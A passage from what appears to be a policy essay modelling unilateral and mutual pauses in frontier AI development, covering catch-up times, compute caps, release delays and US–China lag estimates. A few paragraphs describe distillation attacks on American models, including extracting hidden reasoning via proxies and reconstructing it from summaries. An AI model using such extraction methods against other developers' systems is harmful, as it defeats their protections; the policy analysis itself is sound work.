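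A laboratory that wants to do more safety research without slowing its capability research can take the compute from customers, but may lose them to rivals. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), also by Gan, finds that once customers have little enough compute left, taking compute from capability research generally harms the laboratory less than taking more from customers.

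### A fixed pool of resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead hold the industry's total resources fixed when they compare few firms with many. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, which raises both total speed and the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives. If one of three firms left and the other two inherited its resources, the opposite should happen, with a larger share going to safety.

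In Gan's model, each laboratory has its own compute, so one that leaves takes its chips with it. The remaining two then cut research from 50 to 11 percent of compute, compared with a cut to 35 percent when one laboratory nearly stops. Most of the difference comes from assuming that the industry's total hazard at any given research share is the same with two laboratories as with three. Each remaining laboratory then causes half of that hazard instead of a third, so it has more reason to be careful. If each laboratory's own hazard stays as it was, the hurdle falls only from 8.3 to 7.5 percent a month, which is consistent with the smaller drop.

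In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety reverses when the number of firms passes a critical point. Up to that point, a firm expects achieving AGI to do it more good than harm. With more firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by another firm would hurt them even if they didn't race. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, more resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then spend more on safety as well as speed. In a crowded race, chips released by a pausing firm would be more likely to add to the danger.

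According to the same summary, if one firm can credibly commit to moving slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too. This result is more hopeful than Gan's, where the response depends on the prize and the number of laboratories. But it describes a firm that keeps its resources and moves them from speed to safety. If a firm instead stops and lets its chips and researchers go, its competitors can use them to work faster.

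## The leading country halts and the follower learns from it

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* presents the full version of the opening section's simplified example, in which a follower catches up with a halted leader partly by copying it. The follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion from the leader. The follower races at full speed whatever the leader does, so the model can't show how a pause changes its effort. The model does show how a pause affects the follower's position and the shared danger when that effort stays the same.

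### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Let G be the gap in capability, a the speed of the follower's own research, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower advances at a + δG. If the leader halts when the gap is G₀, the gap shrinks at that speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG).

The solution is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)·e^(−δt) − a/δ.

The follower draws level when G reaches zero, so the catch-up time is

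T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt.

The raw lead depends on the same quantities. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, both countries were moving at a + δG₀. The leader therefore stood where the follower stands now G₀/(a + δG₀) months ago. Dividing the catch-up time by this gives

T/(raw lead) = (1 + u)·ln(1 + u)/u.

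The ratio is close to 1 when there is almost no diffusion. It rises to 1.4 when diffusion and own research contribute equally, and to 2.6 when diffusion contributes ten times as much. The follower needs longer than the raw lead to catch up because it has less left to copy each month after the halt, as in the opening example.

### A six-month lead that lasts a year

The AI Futures Project, the source of the one-year catch-up time in the previous section, also estimates a raw American lead of 4 to 8 months. If the raw lead is six months, the ratio of catch-up time to lead is 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies 3.9/4.9, or about 80 percent, of the follower's progress before the halt.

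Before the halt, both countries' capabilities grow by 1 unit a month, where a unit is one month of the leader's normal progress. The follower's own research contributes 0.2 units of its monthly growth and copying contributes 0.8. Once the leader halts, the follower would need two and a half years to close the six-month gap through its own research alone. With copying, it closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and the remaining 1.9 units in the next six.

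The 80 percent figure is sensitive to its inputs.

| Raw lead | Catch-up time | Share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 94% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 80% |
| 8 months | 12 months | 58% |
| 6 months | 8 months | 45% |

Nobody has measured this share directly. The AI Futures Project reached its one-year estimate partly because it believes that much of China's progress comes from distillation and American algorithms. The 80 percent figure is that belief expressed as a number, so it isn't evidence for the belief.

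By the same formula, the follower would catch up in about 8 months instead of 12 if it responded to the halt by doubling the speed of its own research. Doubling the speed would take four times as much research compute under the square-root rule that Gan uses. If the follower instead halved its speed, it would need about 16 months. Even these large changes in effort move the date by only about four months, because most of the early catching up comes from copying.

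For a given raw lead, a leader can pause longer against a follower that relies heavily on copying, because the follower loses more of its speed when the leader stops. A leader that has halted still gains time by making copying harder. In Gan's full model, where computing power grows, halving the diffusion rate lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months.

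The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States could end up with a larger lead by slowing research while it improves security, because a country that races with poor security may lose its strongest AI models to theft almost as soon as it builds them. In Gan's economic model, where knowledge leaks gradually, a halt can't widen the lead. Theft of a finished AI model would transfer knowledge all at once, so an economic model of gradual leakage probably understates the value of security.

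### How slowly a leader can go

A leader that slows down without halting adds its own speed, v, to the equation:

dG/dt = v − a − δG.

The gap moves towards (v − a)/δ, the level at which these terms cancel. If the leader moves at least as fast as the follower would through its own research alone, this level is zero or higher and the follower never overtakes. If the leader moves more slowly, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader finishes the race first.

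This threshold doesn't depend on copying because a follower can copy only until it catches up, and it needs its own research to overtake the leader. In the six-month example, the leader could cut its speed by almost 80 percent and stay ahead indefinitely.

It would still lose most of its room to halt later. Once the gap has settled, the catch-up time is ln(v/a)/δ.

| Leader's speed, as a share of normal | Gap in the long run, in months of normal progress | How long the leader could then halt |
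|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.0 | 12 months |
| 50% | 2.2 | 6.8 months |
| 25% | 0.4 | 1.6 months |
| 10% | The follower overtakes after 16 months | – |
| 0% | The follower overtakes after 12 months | – |

A leader that runs at half speed for long enough loses more than five months for which it could have halted. This loss is the reason given in the opening section for saving a lead until late in the race.

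In the full model, when both countries have the same capability on the same date, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed. Under the square-root rule, the leader could match that speed with 1.7 percent of its normal research compute. Research normally uses half of the leader's chips, so the leader keeps its lead if it devotes at least 0.86 percent of its total compute to research. If it devotes only 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The common rule that worked best for the three laboratories in the previous section cut research to 0.06 percent, and a country that adopted it alone would fall behind after 13.6 months.

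### Growing compute and a stronger follower

The catch-up time also depends on when the follower resumes development. If both countries pause and the follower later resumes alone, the capability gap is the same as at the start. But both countries' chip stocks have kept growing, which in Gan's calibration doubles the speed of a country's own research every year. After a two-year mutual pause, the follower's own research is four times as fast, and its catch-up time has fallen from 12 months to 5.7.

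How much time the leader has also depends on how the follower makes progress. The next table keeps the raw lead at six months but assumes the follower does its own research instead of copying. It gives the speed of that research relative to the leader's full speed at the same capability and date.

| Diffusion's share of progress | Follower's own research | Catch-up time at the start | After 12 months of mutual pause | After 24 months |
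|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| None, with equal compute | 1.00 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in less than the raw lead. It has today's chips, while the leader covered the same ground with the smaller stock it had up to six months ago. Without diffusion, the catch-up time T solves

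2^(T/12) = 1 + (1 − 2^(−L/12))/κ,

where L is the raw lead in months and κ is the follower's research speed relative to the leader's. Setting L to 6 and κ to 1 gives 4.4 months.

The length of a lead is therefore a poor guide to how long a country can halt without losing it. A six-month lead could allow a halt of a year if the follower mainly copies, or just over four months if it mainly does its own research. In a mutual pause, catch-up time shrinks as the pause goes on, so each side must also detect cheating faster.

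### What the halt does to the shared danger

Gan combines these two countries with the previous section's takeoff model, where the leader's systems alone carry a 75 percent risk at full speed. The follower adds to the danger, and its safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's normally does. If both countries race, the global chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader halts for 12 months and moves its research compute into safety, the chance falls to 29 percent. If both halt for 12 months, it falls to 27 percent.

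A rival's refusal to pause makes only a small difference in the model (29 versus 27), largely because the leader halts at the start of the takeoff period. The follower needs 12 months to reach that level, and its systems are harmless in the model until then, so its progress carries no risk throughout the pause. If the leader halted later, the follower would pass through dangerous levels during the pause.

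Most of the benefit comes from the safety research. If the leader spends a 12-month pause serving customers and does no dedicated safety research, the global chance of catastrophe is still 71 percent. A slower takeoff also weakens the result. When the full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the best single-country pause starts in month 15 and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 87 to 49 percent.

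All these figures depend on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere when the first country completes the takeoff. Gan suggests that the winner might use its AI for a defensive intervention that makes the other country's program safe. After a 12-month halt, the leader finishes in about month 23, when the follower is less than halfway through the capability range, so the follower never reaches the levels that carry most of the risk.

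| | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Both countries continue until they finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader halts for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both halt for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

If the follower keeps going to the end, the leader's pause removes only five percentage points of risk. The case for a unilateral pause then depends on the follower's safety work. If the follower's safety knowledge grew as fast as the leader's normally does, the leader's halt would lower the global risk from 94 to 62 percent. If the follower instead learned at its own slower pace but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47 percent. A leader that can't count on stopping foreign programs after it wins therefore has a strong reason to publish what it learns about safety during a pause.

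### Why some domestic rules raise global risk

A government can slow its companies in ways that spread the delay differently over the takeoff. Under a monthly risk ceiling, companies slow down just enough to keep the estimated danger below a limit. Another rule lets them use only older AI models for their research. A fixed cap on research compute slows every stage. The table gives the global chance of catastrophe under each rule if the danger ends with the first arrival, and divides it by whose systems cause the disaster. (The parts don't always add up exactly because of rounding.)

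| Leader's policy | Global chance | From the leader's systems | From the follower's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| 12-month halt with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% |
| 5% of compute to research, 25% to safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| 0.85% to research, 25% to safety | 67% | 4% | 64% |
| Older models only in AI research | 87% | 51% | 36% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% |

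Without a follower, the risk ceiling would lower the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and the rule on older models would lower it to 68 percent. With a follower racing, both rules make the world less safe than a race would, because they slow the leader mainly near the end. The follower then spends months nearly as capable as the leader, with much less safety knowledge and no risk ceiling.

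A compute cap causes more of its delay early on, when a follower that catches up reaches only weaker systems. But a very tight cap can still let the follower catch up later. With research capped at 0.85 percent, the leader itself causes almost no danger, but its takeoff lasts 47 months and the follower catches up just as it ends.

The AI Futures Project favours slowing down late, and considers a well-run risk ceiling the best of its proposals, because more capable AI can help with safety research. Gan's results are a serious objection to a country following that plan alone. The Project makes an exception where protection against theft and distillation is weak, because spending time at lower capability then gives rivals less to copy. It would also relax the ceiling if China sped up, whereas the simulated ceiling stays fixed however close the follower gets.

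The finding that these rules raise global risk also depends on the assumption that the danger ends once one country reaches the goal. If both countries continue until they reach it, the chance of catastrophe is already 99 percent in a race, so a domestic rule can hardly raise it. The chance is 99 percent under the risk ceiling and 97 percent under the rule on older models.

### Winning back a lost lead

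If the leader halts for too long, the follower overtakes it, but the leader may regain the lead. Gan considers a leader that waits for 36 months while the follower races from the start. The follower passes it after a year, but the leader still completes the takeoff first, in month 39.6.

In the model, the follower has nobody to copy once it is ahead, and its own research is slow. By month 36 it has covered only about a fifth of the takeoff's capability range. The leader returns with 64 times as many chips as it had at the start and passes the follower within two months. It finishes less than two months after that, while the follower alone would have taken until month 48. If the leader had restarted in month 18, six months after losing its lead, it would have retaken the lead in less than a month.

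This recovery depends on the chips that arrive during the halt. If the leader's stock of chips had stayed flat for those 36 months and then resumed growing, the leader would still have needed its usual 18 months and would have finished in month 54, six months after the follower. A country that halts both research and chip purchases could therefore lose permanently in a case where it would have won by halting research alone.

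It also depends on the follower being weak without the leader. Against a follower with equal compute, a leader that halts for more than 4.4 months never regains the lead, because afterwards the follower does research at least as fast. The model may be too pessimistic here, since knowledge flows only from the original leader to the original follower. Once overtaken, the original leader could presumably copy from the new one too.

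Finishing first may also not make up for the time the leader spent behind. In the 36-month example, the follower has the most capable AI in the world for about two years. In an indefinite race like the one Prasad and Welch describe, it could use that time to make military or political gains that the leader can't reverse later.

### When a lead feeds on itself

In Gan's model, research capacity grows at the same rate whichever country is ahead. In reality, a country with better AI may earn more and invest more, which would widen its lead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models two economies in which this can happen. The model doesn't include a pause, but the conditions it gives for a temporary lead to become lasting also determine whether a lead lost in a pause would stay lost.

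The model follows the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI technology (x), in how widely they deploy it (z), in hardware (h), in other capital (k) and in income (y). All the gaps are in logarithms, so a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. After the leader's initial head start ends, the gaps change each year according to

dx/dt = λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = λz·z + ρ·x − τ·max(z − h, 0)

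dh/dt = λh·h + μ·y.

The three λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative λ means the gap closes, for instance through copying. The other terms describe how one gap affects another. Deploying AI widely produces experience that improves the technology, at rate β. Better technology encourages wider deployment, at rate ρ. Higher income pays for more hardware, at rate μ. The τ term slows deployment when it outpaces the available hardware.

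Income depends on all of this through

y = αk + (1 − α)(x + z),

where α is capital's share of output, about 0.3. When hardware is scarce, h replaces z in this formula. If investment responds quickly, the capital gap matches the productivity gap and y is simply x + z. If investment responds slowly, k catches up with y over several years. Slow investment delays the effects of a lead but doesn't stop a lead from growing.

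There are three ways for a small lead to become a lasting one:

- **Better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh copying.** In this case λx is positive, and the technology gap widens by itself.
- **Technology and deployment reinforce each other.** When hardware is plentiful, this happens if βρ is greater than λx·λz, even though both gaps would close if left alone.
- **Income pays for hardware that improves the technology.** When hardware is scarce and investment responds quickly, this happens if βμ is greater than λx·(λh + μ).

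Suppose copying and imitation would each halve their gap in five years, so that λx and λz are both −0.14 and their product is about 0.02. If β and ρ are both 0.1, then βρ is 0.01 and the lead slowly disappears. If both are 0.2, then βρ is 0.04 and the lead grows, with its logarithm doubling about every 11 years.

A similar example shows the role of hardware. With λx at −0.14, λh at −0.2, β at 0.2 and μ at 0.05, βμ is 0.010 and the other side of the condition is 0.021, so the gap closes. If μ rises to 0.1, the gap widens, because βμ is then 0.020 and the other side is 0.014. Sytsma treats a μ of 0.1 as comparable to a wartime mobilisation, with about 10 percent of national income going into AI infrastructure.

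### How often the lead lasts

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying values for these rates. About a fifth converged, and this share was nearly the same whether the leader's head start was 3 months or 24. A longer head start mainly made the eventual gap larger. With quick investment, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46 percent of runs after a 3-month head start, and in 62 percent after a 24-month one.

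These percentages depend on the ranges the simulations draw from, so they are not forecasts. Values of λx are uniformly distributed between −0.30 and 0.50, so five-eighths of the runs start with a technology gap that widens by itself. The upper limit combines estimates of how much automated research could speed up software progress with an assumption that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up. Of the runs that reached a 100-fold income gap, 96 percent had a positive λx. A lasting lead can also be small. In the runs where the gap widened without reaching 100-fold, the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher after 20 years.

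A pause in this model would shrink the gaps between the leader and the follower. If the gaps would have closed anyway, the leader only reaches parity sooner. In a self-reinforcing race, where the gaps grow, the leader loses time, but who is ahead at the end of the pause matters more than by how much. With λx at 0.1, λz at −0.1, both β and ρ at 0.1 and plentiful hardware, the gaps eventually grow by about 14 percent a year, so a pause that halved them would delay any given income advantage by about five years. A pause that left the follower ahead in everything would be much worse for the leader, because the same feedback would then widen the follower's lead.

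Winning back the lead would then be difficult. Sytsma tests what the trailing country can do once the leader's income is five times its own, using only runs in which the gap would otherwise reach 100-fold. The strongest package restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research and investment. It prevented the 100-fold gap within 20 years in 93 percent of runs where technology didn't reinforce itself, but in only 12 percent of runs where it did. Acting earlier raised the second figure to about 25 percent. A milder approach, limiting where the leader could sell its AI, prevented the gap in 19 percent of the first group of runs and under 1 percent of the second.

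The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and never escapes human control. A pause can therefore only hurt the leader in this model, because there is no danger for the pause to reduce.

### Copying speed and retained hardware

The two models assume very different rates at which knowledge spreads. In Gan's calibration, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month, which would halve the gap in six and a half months. In Sytsma's simulations, the fastest convergence takes more than two years to halve the technology gap. That rate is based on studies of how quickly ordinary research loses its value, and it covers technology across a whole economy, which changes more slowly than frontier models do. If AI knowledge spreads as fast as Gan assumes, a lead is much less likely to reinforce itself, whichever country holds it. DeepSeek's four-month response to o1 fits the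 faster rate better, although it is only one case.

Sytsma's equations also help explain why the leader in Gan's example recovers. It falls behind in technology but keeps its advantage in hardware, and a pause limited to research could preserve its lead in deployment as well. If that country is behind in technology by |x|, it starts to regain ground when β·min(z, h) exceeds λx·|x|.

If the rival's AI is 20 percent better and β and λx are both 0.1, the country that paused needs a lead of more than 20 percent in deployment, with enough hardware to support it. If λx is instead 0.5, the top of the simulated range, it needs about two and a half times the rival's deployment. A country that keeps its data centres and customers during a pause therefore has a reasonable chance of recovering from a small technological deficit, unless AI has become very good at improving itself.

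## The United States slows while China carries on

In December 2026, ChinaTalk used rough estimates of how much Chinese AI depends on American work to examine what would happen if the United States slowed down alone. By its figures, Chinese models trail American ones by 6 to 7 months, and would trail by 13 to 14 months if their developers couldn't follow American work. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down without an agreement and probably keep its lead.

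ChinaTalk calls following "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. The term covers both diffusion and the savings from waiting. American developers pay a premium for new datasets and for practice environments, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. A developer that waits can often buy the same material months later for far less and get similar training from it.

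### How far behind China is

Most measurements of the lag are close to Epoch AI's seven-month average. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a later Epoch comparison in which GLM-5.3, from China's Z.ai (also called Zhipu), is six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a lag of six and a half months across dozens of tests. Chris McGuire said in a Council on Foreign Relations discussion that a joint assessment by the American and British governments put Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

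The UK's AI Security Institute found a smaller gap that was closing. According to NDTV, it estimated that China's leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 its estimate was six to ten months.

These figures all measure the raw lead. A country deciding whether to slow down also needs to know how long China will take to match today's best model. Forecasts of when China will match Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed Washington in the spring of 2026, give some idea. In August, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, expected Chinese organisations to have an equivalent by the end of the year, in line with its estimate of an eight-month lag. Another think tank, IAPS, expected one in February 2027, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

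Public release dates also leave out the time models spend inside a company before release. Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their strongest models for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out, so ChinaTalk's author adds a personal estimate of two months to the American lead. Less frequent releases also increase a developer's average lag. If a developer goes from releasing a model every six months to releasing one every year, the average age of its newest model rises from three months to six. Its average lag therefore grows by three months, even if each new model is as close to the frontier on release day as the last.

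### From a compute advantage to a lead in months

IFP uses computing power to estimate how far Chinese laboratories would lag without copying. According to ChinaTalk's account of the calculation, the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. IFP estimates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past.

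A simple formula shows what this conversion implies. Effective compute is the amount of computing power multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Suppose it grows g-fold a year at the frontier, and both countries have equally good algorithms on any given date. A country with C times as much compute then leads by

L = 12·ln C / ln g months.

For C = 16 and L = 13, g is about 13. A year of frontier progress then equals a 13-fold increase in compute, and each doubling of compute equals three and a quarter months of progress.

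The result depends heavily on how people count chips. IFP's August report estimated a tenfold American advantage, which would give a lead of about 11 months. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 in which the United States has 74 percent of the world's high-end AI compute and China has 14 percent, a ratio of 5.3 that would give a lead of just under 8 months. In that case, compute alone would produce a lag about a month longer than the observed one, and copying would make up only that month. However, the Federal Reserve counted each country's total capacity, and a comparison of leading developers is probably a better guide to who can train the strongest models.

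The growth rate is uncertain too. According to the same August report, training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. If chip stocks also quadruple each year, as in Gan's calibration, g is 40 and a 16-fold advantage amounts to a lead of only nine months.

The formula probably understates the lead in one respect, because it assumes China would match American algorithms without help. Developers with more chips can run more experiments, and Epoch's Anson Ho sees little reason to expect developers with fewer to find innovations faster. Chinese developers have made important discoveries about efficiency, including DeepSeek's method for reducing the memory a running model needs, but American companies can use those discoveries too once they are public.

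### How much copying recovers

Chinese companies have tried to copy American models on a large scale. Toner (2026) told the Senate that Anthropic had traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models, made through over 24,000 accounts, to distillation by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By September, Anthropic had found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. These counts don't measure how much the companies' models improved.

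To estimate how much distillation improves a model, IFP relied on evidence such as DeepSeek's own experiments with R1. In one, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months.

Distilling a small model from its own maker's larger one is easier than distilling a near-frontier model from a rival's partly hidden output. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* also notes that a stronger model's outputs can interact unpredictably with what the student model has already learned, and don't always improve it. Other estimates are similar to IFP's but may not be independent. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. IFP's August figure of about seven months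 came from American industry, which wants the government's help against copying and so has a reason to favour a high number.

The 6.5 months attributed to distillation exactly equal the difference between the predicted lead and the observed one. The estimate may be right, or it may include the effects of everything else that helps Chinese developers, such as efficient algorithms and hired staff.

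ChinaTalk's two adjustments are hard to reconcile. If American companies are two months further ahead than their releases suggest, the true lag is about nine months. Adding 6.5 months for distillation, the lag without copying would be more than 15 months. If compute limits that lag to 13 months, all forms of copying together shorten it by only about four months, yet ChinaTalk suspects they shorten it by more than 6.5.

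American defences may already have reduced the benefit of distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests distillers are collecting 90 to 99 percent less data. OpenAI says testers now recover hidden reasoning in less than 1 percent of attempts, down from 54 percent. But resellers in China offer access to Claude through overseas proxies, and some sell their users' prompts and outputs as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and models trained on these reconstructions improved substantially.

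Coding is especially hard to protect from distillation. A model that edits files and runs tests on a customer's machine has to reveal those actions to the customer. A Chinese developer can train its own model on them, test which code works, and improve the model further with reinforcement learning. A distiller can also target particular skills by choosing its prompts (CNAS, 2026). About 13 million of the 16 million exchanges came from MiniMax, which focused on this kind of coding. Coding also matters most for automating AI research, so the defences may be weakest for the skill that is most dangerous to let rivals copy.

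ChinaTalk thinks China is closest to the United States in coding. Gradient Flow judged in April 2026 that the American lead in coding agents was large and not shrinking, but Kimi K3 was released that July and, according to ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, dispelled the impression that American developers were pulling away.

### Giving up part of the compute

Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, so a limit on compute can reduce the leader's compute by a large share and its lead in capability by a smaller one. If American developers give up half of their research compute, their compute advantage falls from 16-fold to 8-fold. They lose one of four doublings, or a quarter of the lead that comes from compute alone.

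The lead that remains after copying depends on how copying works. The table applies the formula above to two cases. In the first, copying closes half of the lead, however long it is. In the second, it closes 6.5 months of the lead, or all of it if the lead is shorter.

| Research compute the US keeps | Advantage over China | Lead without copying | Lead if copying recovers half | Lead if copying recovers up to 6.5 months |
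|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 times | 13.0 months | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 75% | 12 times | 11.7 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 8 times | 9.8 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 25% | 4 times | 6.5 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0 |

If copying closes half the gap, giving up half the compute reduces the actual lead by a quarter. This supports ChinaTalk's view that limits on compute would eliminate a chunk of the United States' lead but probably not all of it. If copying instead closes the gap by a fixed number of months, the same cut halves the lead, and a cut of three-quarters eliminates it. The first assumption seems more realistic, because a follower has less to copy as the gap narrows. But the claim that the lead shrinks proportionally less than compute depends on it.

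These are the leads that remain after the cut has had its full effect. With half the compute, American developers need a little over three months of growth to recover what they gave up, then continue at their old speed. In Gan's model, halving the research share causes a similar delay of about four months. The delay would keep growing if having fewer chips for experiments also slowed the discovery of better algorithms.

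A rule that froze American compute at its present level would be much harsher than one that took away a fixed share. If Chinese compute doubled every six months during the freeze, the American advantage would fall from 16-fold to 4-fold in a year and disappear in two.

Limiting the use of AI in AI research delays progress by a different amount, which depends on how much AI speeds up the work. Giving it up for a year loses about half a month of progress if AI makes research 5 percent faster, and four months if it makes research 50 percent faster. In August 2026, IFP noted that Epoch's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration in capabilities, although Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend. Such a limit would probably sacrifice little progress today but much more once automated research works well, which is also when the case for it would be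 strongest.

The United States can offset a cut in its own compute by reducing China's access to chips, because the formula depends only on the ratio of the two countries' compute. China has more compute than its own factories could supply. IFP estimates that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage in producing AI compute but only a 10-fold advantage in access to it. IFP attributes the difference to approved sales, smuggling, foreign factories that may be making chips for Chinese front companies, and Chinese rental of American chips in overseas data centres. The White House asserts that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

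In November 2026, the Commerce Department began requiring licences for some of these overseas rentals. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), some existing providers need permission by February 2027 to continue, and officials will decide case by case. Their decisions would matter more during an American slowdown, because if American developers rented less capacity abroad, its owners would look for other customers, and Chinese developers would be an obvious choice.

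### Holding finished models back

In a release delay, American research continues at full speed, so the effect on China's lag depends on how much Chinese developers can learn without new public models. Suppose they would be 13 months behind America's best unreleased models if they worked alone, but stay seven months behind the best public models when they have access to them. American companies now hold their models for two months before release, so Chinese developers are nine months behind the best unreleased ones.

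| How long US companies hold a model | Chinese lag behind public US models | Chinese lag behind unreleased US models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 7 months | 9 months |
| 4 months | 7 | 11 |
| 8 months | 5 | 13 |
| 14 months | 1 month ahead | 13 |

Holding models back from release for six more months widens the true American lead from nine months to 13, but shrinks the lead that outsiders can see from seven months to five. With a long enough delay, Chinese models would be the best on the market even though American developers were still just as far ahead. A government that watched only public models might then end the delay in the mistaken belief that the American lead had shrunk.

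The benefit is smaller if knowledge also spreads in other ways. If half of the copying relies on theft, hiring and conversation, six more months of delay add only three months to the Chinese lag, bringing it to 12. A stolen model would do much more damage. IFP says that AI companies can't currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Holding a model back longer gives a thief more time to steal it while it is ahead of everything on the market.

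The example also assumes that American companies can afford to keep up their research while their best products stay off the market. ChinaTalk expects these companies to lose revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese competitors. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours.

Delays also keep models from people who would use them for defence. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives each group its own rate of finding a substitute for a withheld model. The paper assumes baseline rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so 38 percent of the adversaries and 30 percent of the defenders have a substitute after six months. Under these assumptions, a delay aimed at China could hurt a hospital's security team more than a Chinese laboratory. Giving selected defenders early access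 helps only if they finish installing their protection before adversaries find a substitute.

The United States has already moved towards delays. *China's Mythos Moment* quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who described the system in 2026 as "a de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime" for frontier models. Interconnected reports that many observers confidently predicted that delayed or limited American releases would soon end large-scale distillation. But a delay does not remove the models already on sale, and Chinese developers can keep learning from those for a while.

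### What each side concludes

American officials who reject a slowdown consider the country's lead over China too small to give up any of it. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, estimated the lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts". On the numbers above, giving up half the research compute would shorten it by between one and a half and three and a quarter months. Sacks could fairly call that a large loss, but the United States would still be ahead.

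Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants democracies to slow down by no more than their lead over China, and to keep that lead as large as possible. If they slow by more, he argues, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Applying this rule requires knowing how large a lead is enough, but Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, found that nobody she asked in Washington could say. She thinks the obstacle is mostly psychological. If people take every Chinese success in any field as evidence that China is catching up, no measured gap will reassure them.

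Those who think the United States could regulate alone expect it to lose little ground to China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the effect of concrete safety demands on the race at perhaps 1 or 2 percent. That estimate is of little use for predicting the effect of a deep cut in research. IFP takes a position between this one and Amodei's. It would prepare to slow only the kinds of automated research that cross a danger threshold, and in the meantime try to extend the American lead, possibly to more than two years.

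The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that China stays a few months behind the United States because it repeatedly copies American AI, and favours a crackdown. A steady lag could also arise without copying if both countries' compute grew at the same rate. ChinaTalk also cites China's dependence on American AI, but to argue that the United States could slow down without losing too much. A successful crackdown would lengthen the American lead, but it would also weaken part of ChinaTalk's argument, because a Chinese developer that no longer copied American AI would lose little when the United States slowed down.

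A commentary from Fudan University describes the accusations of distillation as groundwork for wider American controls, noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now use the Frontier Model Forum, which they helped to found for safety research, to act against Chinese competitors. The commentary is about distillation rather than a slowdown, but its readers have an obvious reason to suspect Amodei's plan too. If an American slowdown came with tighter chip controls, a Chinese official could easily see it as containment and would then have less reason to match it.

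### Whether Chinese developers would work harder

ChinaTalk estimates what Chinese developers would lose from an American slowdown, but not whether they would change their own effort. Events in late 2026 give some evidence on that question. Z.ai missed its planned November release of its flagship GLM-5.5, partly because of better defences against distillation, according to sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

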